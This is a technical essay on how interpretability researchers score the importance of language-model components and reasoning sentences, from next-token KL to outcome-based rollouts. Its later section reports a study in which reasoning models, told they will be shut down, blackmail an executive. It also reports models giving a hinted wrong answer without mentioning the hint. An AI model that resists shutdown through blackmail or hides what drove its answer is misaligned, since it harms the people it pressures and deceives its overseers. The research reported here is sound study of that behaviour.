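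The two scores lead to different decisions about a weight that strongly affects predictions but makes them worse. A researcher can discard it when trying to recover what the model has learned, but needs it to explain the model's mistakes. The next-token view in its plain form corresponds to effectiveness, since helpfulness also depends on which token actually came next.

### Using the output to choose the components

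If the units are the problem, one response is to define them by their effect on the output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders. An end-to-end autoencoder puts its reconstruction of the activations back into the model. It is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the original output and the new one while using few features, rather than to reproduce the activations themselves.

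On the small model GPT-2, a standard autoencoder used an average of 69.4 features at a time and raised the loss by 0.145 nats. An end-to-end autoencoder raised the loss by almost the same amount with only 27.5 features. So well over half of the features the standard autoencoder used contributed little to the predictions.

But the new features left activations in later layers much further from the original ones, so the model may have been reaching a similar prediction through different computations. Because matching the output did not guarantee a faithful account of how the model produces it, Braun and colleagues trained a third version that also had to reproduce the later activations. It used 36.8 features, with a loss increase of 0.125 nats, and its later activations were about as close to the originals as the standard autoencoder's.

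*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies the same idea to weights. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 (it should be removable, wholly or in part, without changing the output) to 1 (it has to stay). Training penalises high estimates and the KL divergence caused by partly or wholly removing the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents.

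The method requires that the unnecessary subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing either one alone would change the output but removing both would not, so a test that removes everything unnecessary at once would discard the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as necessary. They can't try every combination, so they train on random ones and on ones an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage.

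They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each position. When they varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the total in use, counted slightly differently, stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In the transcoders they tested for comparison, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the subcomponents reflect something in the network and not just the size of the description.

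The claim that everything else is removable holds only roughly. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination and 25 nats after 160 steps, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search is not necessarily desirable, but there is no agreed point to stop the search.

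### What a difference in loss means

A rise in loss is hard to judge without a reference point. Researchers often use the loss after setting the activations to zero, and report what percentage of the difference between that loss and the intact model's loss a reconstruction recovers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% for GPT-4. But zeroing the residual stream ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the intact loss were 2 nats and the zeroed loss 12, a reconstruction that raised the loss by 0.2 nats would score 98%.

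Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the damage from inserting an autoencoder by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. Matching the loss of GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted would take 10% of GPT-4's original training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues made the same conversion by finding when their model had reached a given loss during its own training. The intact model had a loss of 2.71 nats. Keeping all the subcomponents and dropping only the remainder they failed to capture gave 2.72, equivalent to 82% of the training compute. Removing random amounts of the unnecessary subcomponents gave 2.84, equivalent to 27%. Removing those subcomponents completely gave 2.94, a rise of 0.23 nats over the intact model and equivalent to 12% of the compute.

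Such small differences cost so much because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end. A common approximation is that loss falls towards a floor $L_{\min}$ as a power of compute, with exponent $\alpha$. A model with loss $L$ that becomes worse by $\Delta$ then matches one trained with a fraction

$$f = \Big(1 + \frac{\Delta}{L - L_{\min}}\Big)^{-1/\alpha}$$

of the compute. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a model 1 nat above the floor, a rise of 0.1 nats leaves 39%. For a better model, only 0.2 nats above the floor, the same rise leaves less than 2%. (These values are illustrative.) A fixed threshold in nats therefore tolerates more and more damage as models improve.

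Pruning 70% of the virtual weights in Turner's model raised its loss by only 0.01 nats, but in Bushnaq's model a rise of about that size was equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The equivalent reduction in compute was probably smaller for Turner's model, because its loss was still falling when training stopped. Converting loss into compute also doesn't show which abilities have gone, because a damaged model can have the same loss as an early version of itself and make quite different mistakes.

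### One feature, many effects

A single score also doesn't show what a component does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the logits in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. If a feature always had the same effect on the output, the changes would all point in the same direction.

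The features rarely had a single consistent direction. One group came from a test about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 feature results with enough data, only 25 showed a single consistent direction, about a fifth had effects confined to a few directions, and most of the rest were too scattered to fit any simple pattern. The other group was 239 features that were active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only three of these had a consistent direction.

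The copying features did matter. On a task where the model had to find the label for certain trigger words, removing nine copying features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. We should expect a feature that helps with copying to have variable effects, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits.

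The Fisher score can still be used in this case because it averages the size of the effect and ignores its direction. But two features with equal scores may need very different explanations. "Raises the probability of France" might be adequate for one, while the other needs a description of an operation and what it acts on. The finding comes from one layer of one model, and many of the features had no well-defined pattern, so the exact proportions may not hold for other layers or models.

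### What to put in a component's place

All of these scores depend on what replaces the component's output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for this output, so removing a component means writing some other value in its place. Researchers often use zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input (called resampling). Zero is not necessarily neutral, because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a component's resting state.

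The approximation from earlier shows how the choices differ. Suppose a neuron's contribution to the logits is proportional to its activation, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and ignore any link between the activation and the model's probabilities. The Fisher score is then proportional to the average squared change in the activation:

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resampling: } 2\sigma^2.$$

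The ranking of two neurons with the same outgoing weights can depend on what replaces their activations. If the first has mean 2 and variance 0.01, and the second has mean 0 and variance 1, the first counts as four times as important when activations are replaced by zero, but the second counts as a hundred times as important when they are replaced by their means. Resampling ranks these neurons in the same order as mean replacement, but the two methods can disagree when effects are nonlinear or when many components change at once.

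The choice of replacement value makes a large difference in practice. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit, meaning a set of components that supposedly carries out a computation, and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeros inflated the circuit's result because most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the other components removes that push.

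The choice of replacement value can produce an apparent finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one band of inputs appeared to work slightly better on that band than on others, as if they were specialised. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values were resampled, not significant in any model when they were averages, and absent when they were zeros.

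Whether a value is replaced with zero or with an average sometimes hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged weight matrices by setting chosen weights either to zero or to the matrix's average. The median gap in next-token KL between the two methods was about 2%. But the average weight was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so the two interventions were nearly the same. They can differ more for an activation, whose average can be far from zero.

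### When other components compensate

The other difficulty arises even if everyone agrees on the replacement. When researchers remove a component, other components often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) includes a toy model of how this can mislead. A component's output $x$ equals its input $u$, and the model's output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the contribution of a later component. In one version, $f = -x$, so the later component cancels the first one's contribution and the model's output is always zero. In the other version, $f$ is zero as long as $x = u$ but becomes $u$ if someone removes $x$, so the model's output is $u$ with or without $x$.

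Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both versions, so $x$ scores zero in both. In the first version, $x$ has no effect on the output. In the second, $x$ is fully responsible for the output while the network is intact, and a backup takes over when $x$ is removed. If the backup is inactive until then, removing it alone also changes nothing, so a researcher who tested the two separately would discard both.

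Researchers disagree about how much self-repair is a reaction to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of it is opposition from later components that was already present before the damage. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal a component carries and found that later components often responded linearly, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$. This held for 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested, across four models. If a component adds 3 to a logit and a later one always takes away a third of that, the net contribution is 2. Removing the first component also removes the opposition, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The later component is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop looks like the network repairing a third of the damage. On this account the removal score is correct, because 2 is the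 component's net contribution.

Other evidence suggests that counterweights don't explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads, one after another, from the model Pythia-410M. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, heads that normally suppress copying did less and less, much as a counterweight would, while backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce this increase, so the backup heads must have been responding to an indirect effect of the removals.

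*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes use of the problem by first removing a circuit and then measuring which of the remaining components have become important. Components that scored low in the intact network can turn out to be backups. Importance measured this way depends on which other components are still present, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The roughly 10,000 subcomponents in Bushnaq's model form about 50 million pairs alone. A method that requires unnecessary components to be removable in any combination can't discard both a component and its only backup. But if either is enough on its own, the method can meet the requirement by keeping either one, and the next-token distribution gives no reason to prefer the one the network normally uses.

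## Why a tangent that returns to the topic misleads the next-token measure

Under the next-token measure, a component is safe to discard if its effect on the predictions is small enough. The commenter on *Renormalization Redux* worried that a researcher using this measure would keep a component with a large effect even if the text ends up in the same place without it. A few lines of algebra make this objection exact.

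### Where the divergence goes

The chain rule splits the divergence between two distributions over whole texts token by token. We can also split the same total by outcome. Each text has one outcome, so the probability of a text is the probability of its outcome times the probability of that text among all those with the same outcome. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the intact and altered models' probabilities, and averaging over texts that the intact model writes, gives

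$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_O\,\|\,Q_O) + \mathbb{E}_{o\sim P_O}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big],$$

where $P_O$ and $Q_O$ are the two models' distributions over outcomes. The first term on the right is the difference in outcomes. The second is the difference between the texts by which the two models reach the same outcome, including their wording, their order and their tangents.

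Neither term can be negative, so the divergence between outcomes is never larger than the divergence between texts (the data-processing inequality). It can be much smaller, or even zero, when differences in how the texts are written account for most or all of the total. A score based on token divergences gives only the total, so it can't separate the two terms.

### Two components in the wrong order

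Suppose component C does the job of the railway neuron in the train example and component D does the job of the carrying neuron, with more extreme (and still invented) numbers. The intact model goes off on a tangent half the time, and its answer is right nine times in ten whether it does or not. Removing C cuts the chance of a tangent to 0.01 and leaves the answer alone. The divergence at the token where the tangent would begin is

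$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.956 - 0.342 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

Removing D has no effect on tangents but lowers the probability of the right answer, at the token that decides it, from 0.9 to 0.7. The divergence there is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116 \text{ nats}.$$

| | Removing C | Removing D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tangent | 0.50 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
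| Chance of the right answer | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.7 |
| Divergence between texts | 1.61 nats | 0.116 nats |
| Divergence between answers | 0 | 0.116 nats |

C's token score is about 14 times D's, although only D affects the answer. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence reduces the ratio to about four, but C still scores higher. The score can also overstate C's effect on the answer without limit. If removing C made tangents as rare as one in a million, C's score would rise to 6.2 nats and the answers would still be the same.

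These figures assume that the program samples each token from the model's probabilities. The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that a different loop around the same network would define a different distribution over whole texts. For example, a program that always takes the most probable token would give the right answer whether that answer had probability 0.9 or 0.7. Removing D would then change no answers, although D would have the same score in nats as it does under sampling. How much D matters to a chosen outcome therefore depends on the loop as well as the weights.

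### What a small total guarantees

The objection doesn't affect the guarantee that Pinsker's inequality gives when the total divergence is small. If the divergence between texts is 0.02 nats, for example, no outcome's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.10$.

The bound is fairly tight for D. At 0.116 nats, it limits the shift in the rate of right answers to 24 points, and the actual shift is 20. For C, at 1.61 nats, the limit is 90 points, but the rate doesn't change. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points, so the bound no longer excludes any possible shift.

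The total divergence over a long text is seldom small. The bound guarantees that every outcome's probability stays within one percentage point only if the total is at most 0.0002 nats, which is 0.0000002 nats per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. When Turner and colleagues pruned 70% of the virtual weights in their tiny model, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats per token. If the divergence from the unpruned model was of similar size, it would total about 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. Anyone who simplifies a model that much needs other evidence that the outcomes haven't changed much.

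The guarantee also applies to the model's own rollouts, but researchers mostly measure divergence on existing text, such as web pages. If a component matters mainly in situations created by the model's own output, a low score on web pages is weak evidence of how much it matters.

### Small effects that add up

Tangents make the token score overstate a component's importance. The score can also understate it, most simply because it averages over tokens. A component with an average effect of 0.001 nats per token looks negligible, but over 1,000 tokens the total is 1 nat. By the Pinsker bound, an effect of that size could shift an outcome's probability by up to 71 percentage points.

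A shift of nearly that size is possible. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token program with a 0.01% chance of an error at each token, and any error breaks the program. If removing a component raises that chance to 0.1%, the divergence is only 0.00067 nats per token, but the chance of a working program falls from 90% to 37%.

Component C averages 0.0016 nats per token over the same number of tokens, more than twice as much, although it has no effect on the answer. Adding up the divergences instead of averaging them makes the size of the effect easier to see, but C's total is still higher, at 1.61 nats compared with 0.67.

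### Effects that skip the next token

A component can also affect a later token without affecting the next one, because attention heads at later positions can use its activation directly. A score that covers only the next token misses such effects, but the sum over a whole text includes them.

To find out how features divide between the two roles, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, removed a feature $w$ at a single position $i$ and recorded the KL divergence $d_j$ in the prediction of each later token $j$. They then calculated

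$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

which compares the total effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one. If $Q(w)$ is 5, a score that stops at the next token captures only a sixth of the feature's total effect on predictions.

They applied this to sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Features that respond to code and other formal text were much more common at both extremes of $Q$ than in the middle. The high values make sense, since reading code means keeping track of structure, such as an open bracket, that may not matter until many tokens later. Next-token scores are probably most misleading for these features.

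It is not obvious why training on next-token prediction would produce features that don't help with the next token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two explanations for why an activation can be useful later. In pre-caching, the network learns to compute something at one position because it will be useful at a later position. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

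The researchers trained "myopic" models to separate the two explanations. In these models, the loss at one position could not influence what the network learned to compute at earlier positions. The first test was an artificial task in which a model occasionally had to add up the sines of the ten preceding numbers. Ordinary models did well by computing each sine as its number arrived, even when about 90% of the sines would never be needed. Myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answers zero.

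On real text the difference was small. A myopic model of GPT-2's size reached a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary one and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, although pre-caching became more important as model size increased to 2.8 billion parameters. Their training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

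Rofin and colleagues later found a much larger difference, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Simple syntax, such as parts of speech, was almost as easy to read from the myopic models' activations, so pre-caching presumably serves something more complex. They also explained that because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a feature that is useful at one position will also appear at others where it has no use. A feature with no effect on the next token may help predict a later one, or it may be a by-product of shared weights, and a researcher has to follow its effects forward to find out which.

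Predicting a later token from an activation is not enough to show anticipation. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single activation in Gemma 2. These maps relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on features that mainly affect the next token. Much of what looks like anticipation may therefore arise because neighbouring tokens depend on similar information. How far ahead the information in a network extends also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a network generates text from a formal grammar, its internal computation carries information mainly about the next few tokens, while in path-finding tasks it also carries a good deal about later ones.

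### Planned rhymes

Rhyming verse provides stronger evidence, because the rhyme constrains a word several tokens ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared hunger to a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

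A simpler method later produced similar results in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) calculated the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another. They added this difference at a single position at the end of the first line. In all but the weakest models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the unaltered model rhymed at all.

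To check whether the words before the rhyme had also changed, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme when completing unaltered lines. The remaining words of the second line therefore led towards the new rhyme even without the first line.

In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried 59 to 93% of the effect on word choice in the four couplets examined. Both heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but contributed much at only a few positions, usually near the end of that line. A next-token score taken at the end of the first line would presumably miss most of this effect, because a comma or a line break comes next whatever the rhyme will be.

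Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words before it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model met this standard on a short task. When asked what to call someone who handles financial records, it activated features for "accountant" in time to write "an" rather than "a". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and most of the effect passed through other features that select the article. In rhyming couplets, however, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the line far in advance.

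The "accountant" features affect the next token, so a next-token score would count them. But someone who described them only by that effect would conclude that they choose between "a" and "an", and would miss the word "accountant", which explains the choice.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) raises further doubt by testing whether models use the information present at the line break. Linear classifiers trained on activations at that position could predict the coming rhyme in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (48 to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although replacing the activation at the rhyme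 word itself did have an effect. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it.

The results of the two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues also found that most models responded mainly to changes at the rhyme word, and that changes at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The remaining dispute is whether a model that keeps attending to the last word of the previous line has a plan. An importance measure doesn't need to settle this, because in either case an activation at the end of the first line determines a word that comes, on average, about eight tokens after the line break.

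Even if we measure effects through to the rhyme, we can miss the components responsible by testing them one at a time. Ma and Rui replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and detected no effect from any of them. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of completions.

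### When a tangent does not wash out

We called C's high score misleading on the assumption that the answer is right nine times in ten with or without a tangent. If a tangent instead lowers the chance of a right answer by $\Delta$, then removing C, which lowers the chance of a tangent by 0.49, raises the rate of right answers by $0.49\,\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is more than about 41 percentage points, C affects the answer more than D does, and the token score ranks the two correctly.

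Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, measured how much a detour can harm the performance of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The problems covered mathematics, science and programming. The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They began each model's working with a passage it had not written, and left the working unfinished so that the model could change course. The passage was empty rambling, working for an unrelated question, working for a slightly altered version of the question, or a solution with a wrong answer.

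Without these insertions, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a fall of at least 64 percentage points. C overtakes D at a fall of 41 points, well below that. Empty rambling did less harm than worked steps for an unrelated question, so the harm from a tangent seems to depend heavily on what it contains.

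When Yang and colleagues asked directly whether a passage about another question was helpful, most models could tell that it wasn't, but they still had difficulty recovering from such passages. Larger models were better at recognizing irrelevant passages but worse at recovering from short detours. After only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model was right 1.3 times as often as the largest.

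Yang and colleagues then read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after such short passages. In 16 of the successes, the model detected while working that it was on the wrong question. In nine it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the unrelated material. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked the steps of the wrong problem and did not detect that the problem was wrong.

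Prompting the models to reconsider helped only partly. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or complete working for an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. For the other passages, the gain was 2 to 13 points.

These results probably exaggerate the harm of ordinary tangents. The irrelevant passages came from work on other questions, and the complete ones ended with an answer to the wrong question. A model that drifts into a remark about railway time has generated that remark itself, while the original question still influenced its predictions, so it may return to the topic more easily. Yang and colleagues inserted passages because detours in a model's own reasoning are hard to identify, or even to define. The models date from early 2025,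 so current ones may recover at quite different rates.

Still, the experiment is enough to rule out discarding a component merely because it produces tangents. A return to the topic doesn't prove that a tangent was harmless, either. In two of the 30 failures, the model returned to the right question and then made a mistake. We can't tell from a single text whether it would have made that mistake without the tangent. That requires comparing how often the answer is right with and without the tangent, over many rollouts.

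## The view that what matters is what changes the final outcome

On the outcome view, a component matters to the extent that changing it changes how often the model's finished texts end in one outcome rather than another.

The main argument for this view is that people mostly use language models for the final result. Measuring that result also corrects next-token scores that are too high or too low. A component that only starts harmless tangents, like component C, scores zero. Small effects that add up over 1,000 tokens count in full, as does an activation that settles a rhyme eight tokens later, because the experiment includes everything between the intervention and the end of the text. The measurement is also easy to interpret, since a fall of ten percentage points in right answers doesn't have to be converted into training compute.

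### From an intervention to a score

To score a component by outcome, a researcher has to:

1. Choose the prompts, and the outcome to record for each finished text.
2. Sample a few hundred rollouts from the intact model and sort them by outcome.
3. Intervene on the component, keep the intervention in place while the model writes, and sample as many rollouts again.
4. Sort the new rollouts by the same rule and compare the two sets of frequencies.

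If outcome $k$ has frequency $p_k$ in the intact model and $q_k$ in the altered one, a simple comparison is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

With two possible outcomes, this distance is the change in the rate of either one. KL divergence also works, but it becomes infinite if the altered model never produces an outcome that the intact one did, which happens easily in small samples. Both distances are estimated from samples, so they can be above zero even for a component that does nothing. If a model is right half the time, two batches of 100 rollouts from the same unaltered model differ by 5.6 percentage points on average.

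Sorting means putting texts that differ in wording but not in meaning into the same group. For multiple-choice questions, a short program or a second language model can extract the letter of the answer. For behaviour, researchers usually describe a few categories and have a second model assign each text to one. That model's mistakes can hide part of a real difference. If it mislabels one text in ten at random, in either direction, a true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4.

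### Tokens where the answer changes

The best-developed outcome studies score pieces of text rather than parts of the network. Without modifying the model, they change a word or sentence it has written and let it continue from there.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how changing a single token affects the final answer. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had GPT-3.5 answer each one by always choosing the most probable token. Then, at every token of the answer, they substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these by the probabilities of the alternatives gave an outcome distribution for every position in the text. Each text took about a million tokens to analyse.

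A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the texts on a task of joining the last letters of names. It found at least one in 43% of the texts for exam questions from many subjects, 27 to 32% for mathematics and multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories with two permitted endings, and none for a puzzle about coin flips. In one factual question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until the model had to name an American actress born on a certain date. The model wrote "Mia Sara", who was born in a different year, and nearly every continuation from that token on ended with her name.

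Some forks looked trivial. In one word problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by", although the bracket contained only a few words of information that the solution didn't need.

With 30 samples per alternative, real changes are hard to tell from noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 200 samples on 100 multiple-choice questions, and with 1,000 on a few of them, using two models with 8 billion parameters. As the number of samples grew, the jagged curves became smooth, except for sharp changes at a few forking points. The differences between independent batches shrank with the square root of the batch size, as expected from sampling noise. So at most positions, adding one token hardly changes the odds of the final answer. This supports the worry about tangents, at least for multiple-choice questions and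 texts of up to about 1,500 tokens.

### Sentences, and whether they come back

A single token is often too small a unit to interpret. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead scores whole sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model. It uses ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and the model generated 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence.

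When a model rewrites a sentence, it often produces the same thought in other words, and such a rollout reveals little about what the sentence contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore converted each sentence into a vector with an embedding model, which places sentences of similar meaning in similar directions. They kept only rollouts where the cosine of the angle between the old sentence's vector and the new one's was below 0.8, the median in their data. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

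$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced by a different thought})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big].$$

If the model nearly always repeats the thought, few rollouts survive the filter and the estimate becomes unreliable.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier steps scored highest. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, ranks sentences that carry out calculations highest. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. With full rollouts, in which the model finishes its reasoning, the rate of the correct answer, 19, jumped at that sentence. With forced answers it did not, because the model had yet to do the conversion. Both methods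 measure the final answer, so the disagreement comes entirely from how much reasoning the model can do between the sentence and the answer.

When researchers replace a sentence in a model's text, its content may reappear a few sentences later, much as a backup component can take over when the original is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the sentence onwards and find the closest match to the original sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample from there, and they count the rounds until the content no longer reappears. They then compute a refined importance score using only rollouts in which the content never reappears.

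Their test case was a fictional company where an AI model reads the staff's emails. The model learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as statements that survival comes first, disappeared after one to four rounds, and their refined scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that formed a plan had higher refined scores, whereas the unrefined score had differed little between the kinds of sentence.

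The low scores for self-preservation sentences are more convincing than the high scores for planning sentences. A rollout that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will almost certainly not end in blackmail, so selecting such rollouts would give planning sentences a high score even if writing the plan down had no effect of its own. The same selection should tend to inflate the self-preservation scores, yet they were tiny. As Macar and colleagues acknowledge, though, a sentence's lack of influence doesn't prove that the network contains nothing like a drive to preserve itself.

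The choice of replacement matters as much for sentences as for activations. When Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt or ethical concern that were handwritten or taken from another model or text, the rate of blackmail barely changed, and models often ignored or overrode the insertions. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

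Scoring sentences one at a time can miss an effect that is spread over many sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 texts in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then took longer and longer openings of each text, adding one sentence at a time, put each opening after a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole text. When this happens, each sentence has a small score, so a researcher who discards every sentence below a threshold could discard the entire effect.

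### From sentences to components

A sentence score identifies the step in the text at which the outcome changed, but not the weights or heads that made the model write that step, which someone simplifying the network needs to know. The list above gives the procedure for components, but it has been used much less.

Bogdan and colleagues measured how removing groups of attention heads changed a model's accuracy. They focused on what they call receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. On 32 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% when they removed other heads from the same layers. That gap is statistically significant, but it comes from removing about a quarter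 of the model's heads together, so it doesn't give a score for any single head.

A follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, combined the two kinds of experiment by removing 20 receiver heads and then scoring the sentences again. Planning sentences became more important. But the follow-up tested only one problem, and with 12 rollouts a rate near 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the result is at most suggestive.

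In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) intervened on a direction in activation space. They collected 500 rollouts of a 3-billion-parameter model that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that ended in another, then subtracted the second set's average activation from the first's. Adding this vector while the model wrote should push it towards the chosen answer. They measured the push by sampling ten continuations at each point in a text and subtracting the answer's usual frequency from its frequency in those continuations.

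One question asked for the profit or loss on a book sold at 25.75, given that selling it at 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The right answer is a 3% profit. Adding the vector for that answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", but had almost no effect afterward. Across the four texts in the study, the intervention's success at a given token correlated at 0.64 with how likely the answer still was at that token (both on a logarithmic scale). A direction's outcome score therefore depends heavily on when the intervention starts, and a researcher who tested this one only late in the text would conclude that it did nothing.

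### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing something and watching the outcome is a test of whether the outcome needs it. The opposite test supplies the thing alone and measures how far it leads towards the outcome. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, used both to decide which tokens of a model's working it could do without. Let $x$ be a question, $c$ the model's written working, $a$ the correct answer and $h_i$ the residual stream at token $i$ of the working. The necessity of the token is

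$$\phi_i = \ln p(a \mid x, c) - \ln p(a \mid x, c \text{ with } h_i \text{ set to zero}),$$

and its sufficiency is

$$\psi_i = \ln p(a \mid x, \text{no working, } h_i \text{ inserted}) - \ln p(a \mid x, \text{no working}).$$

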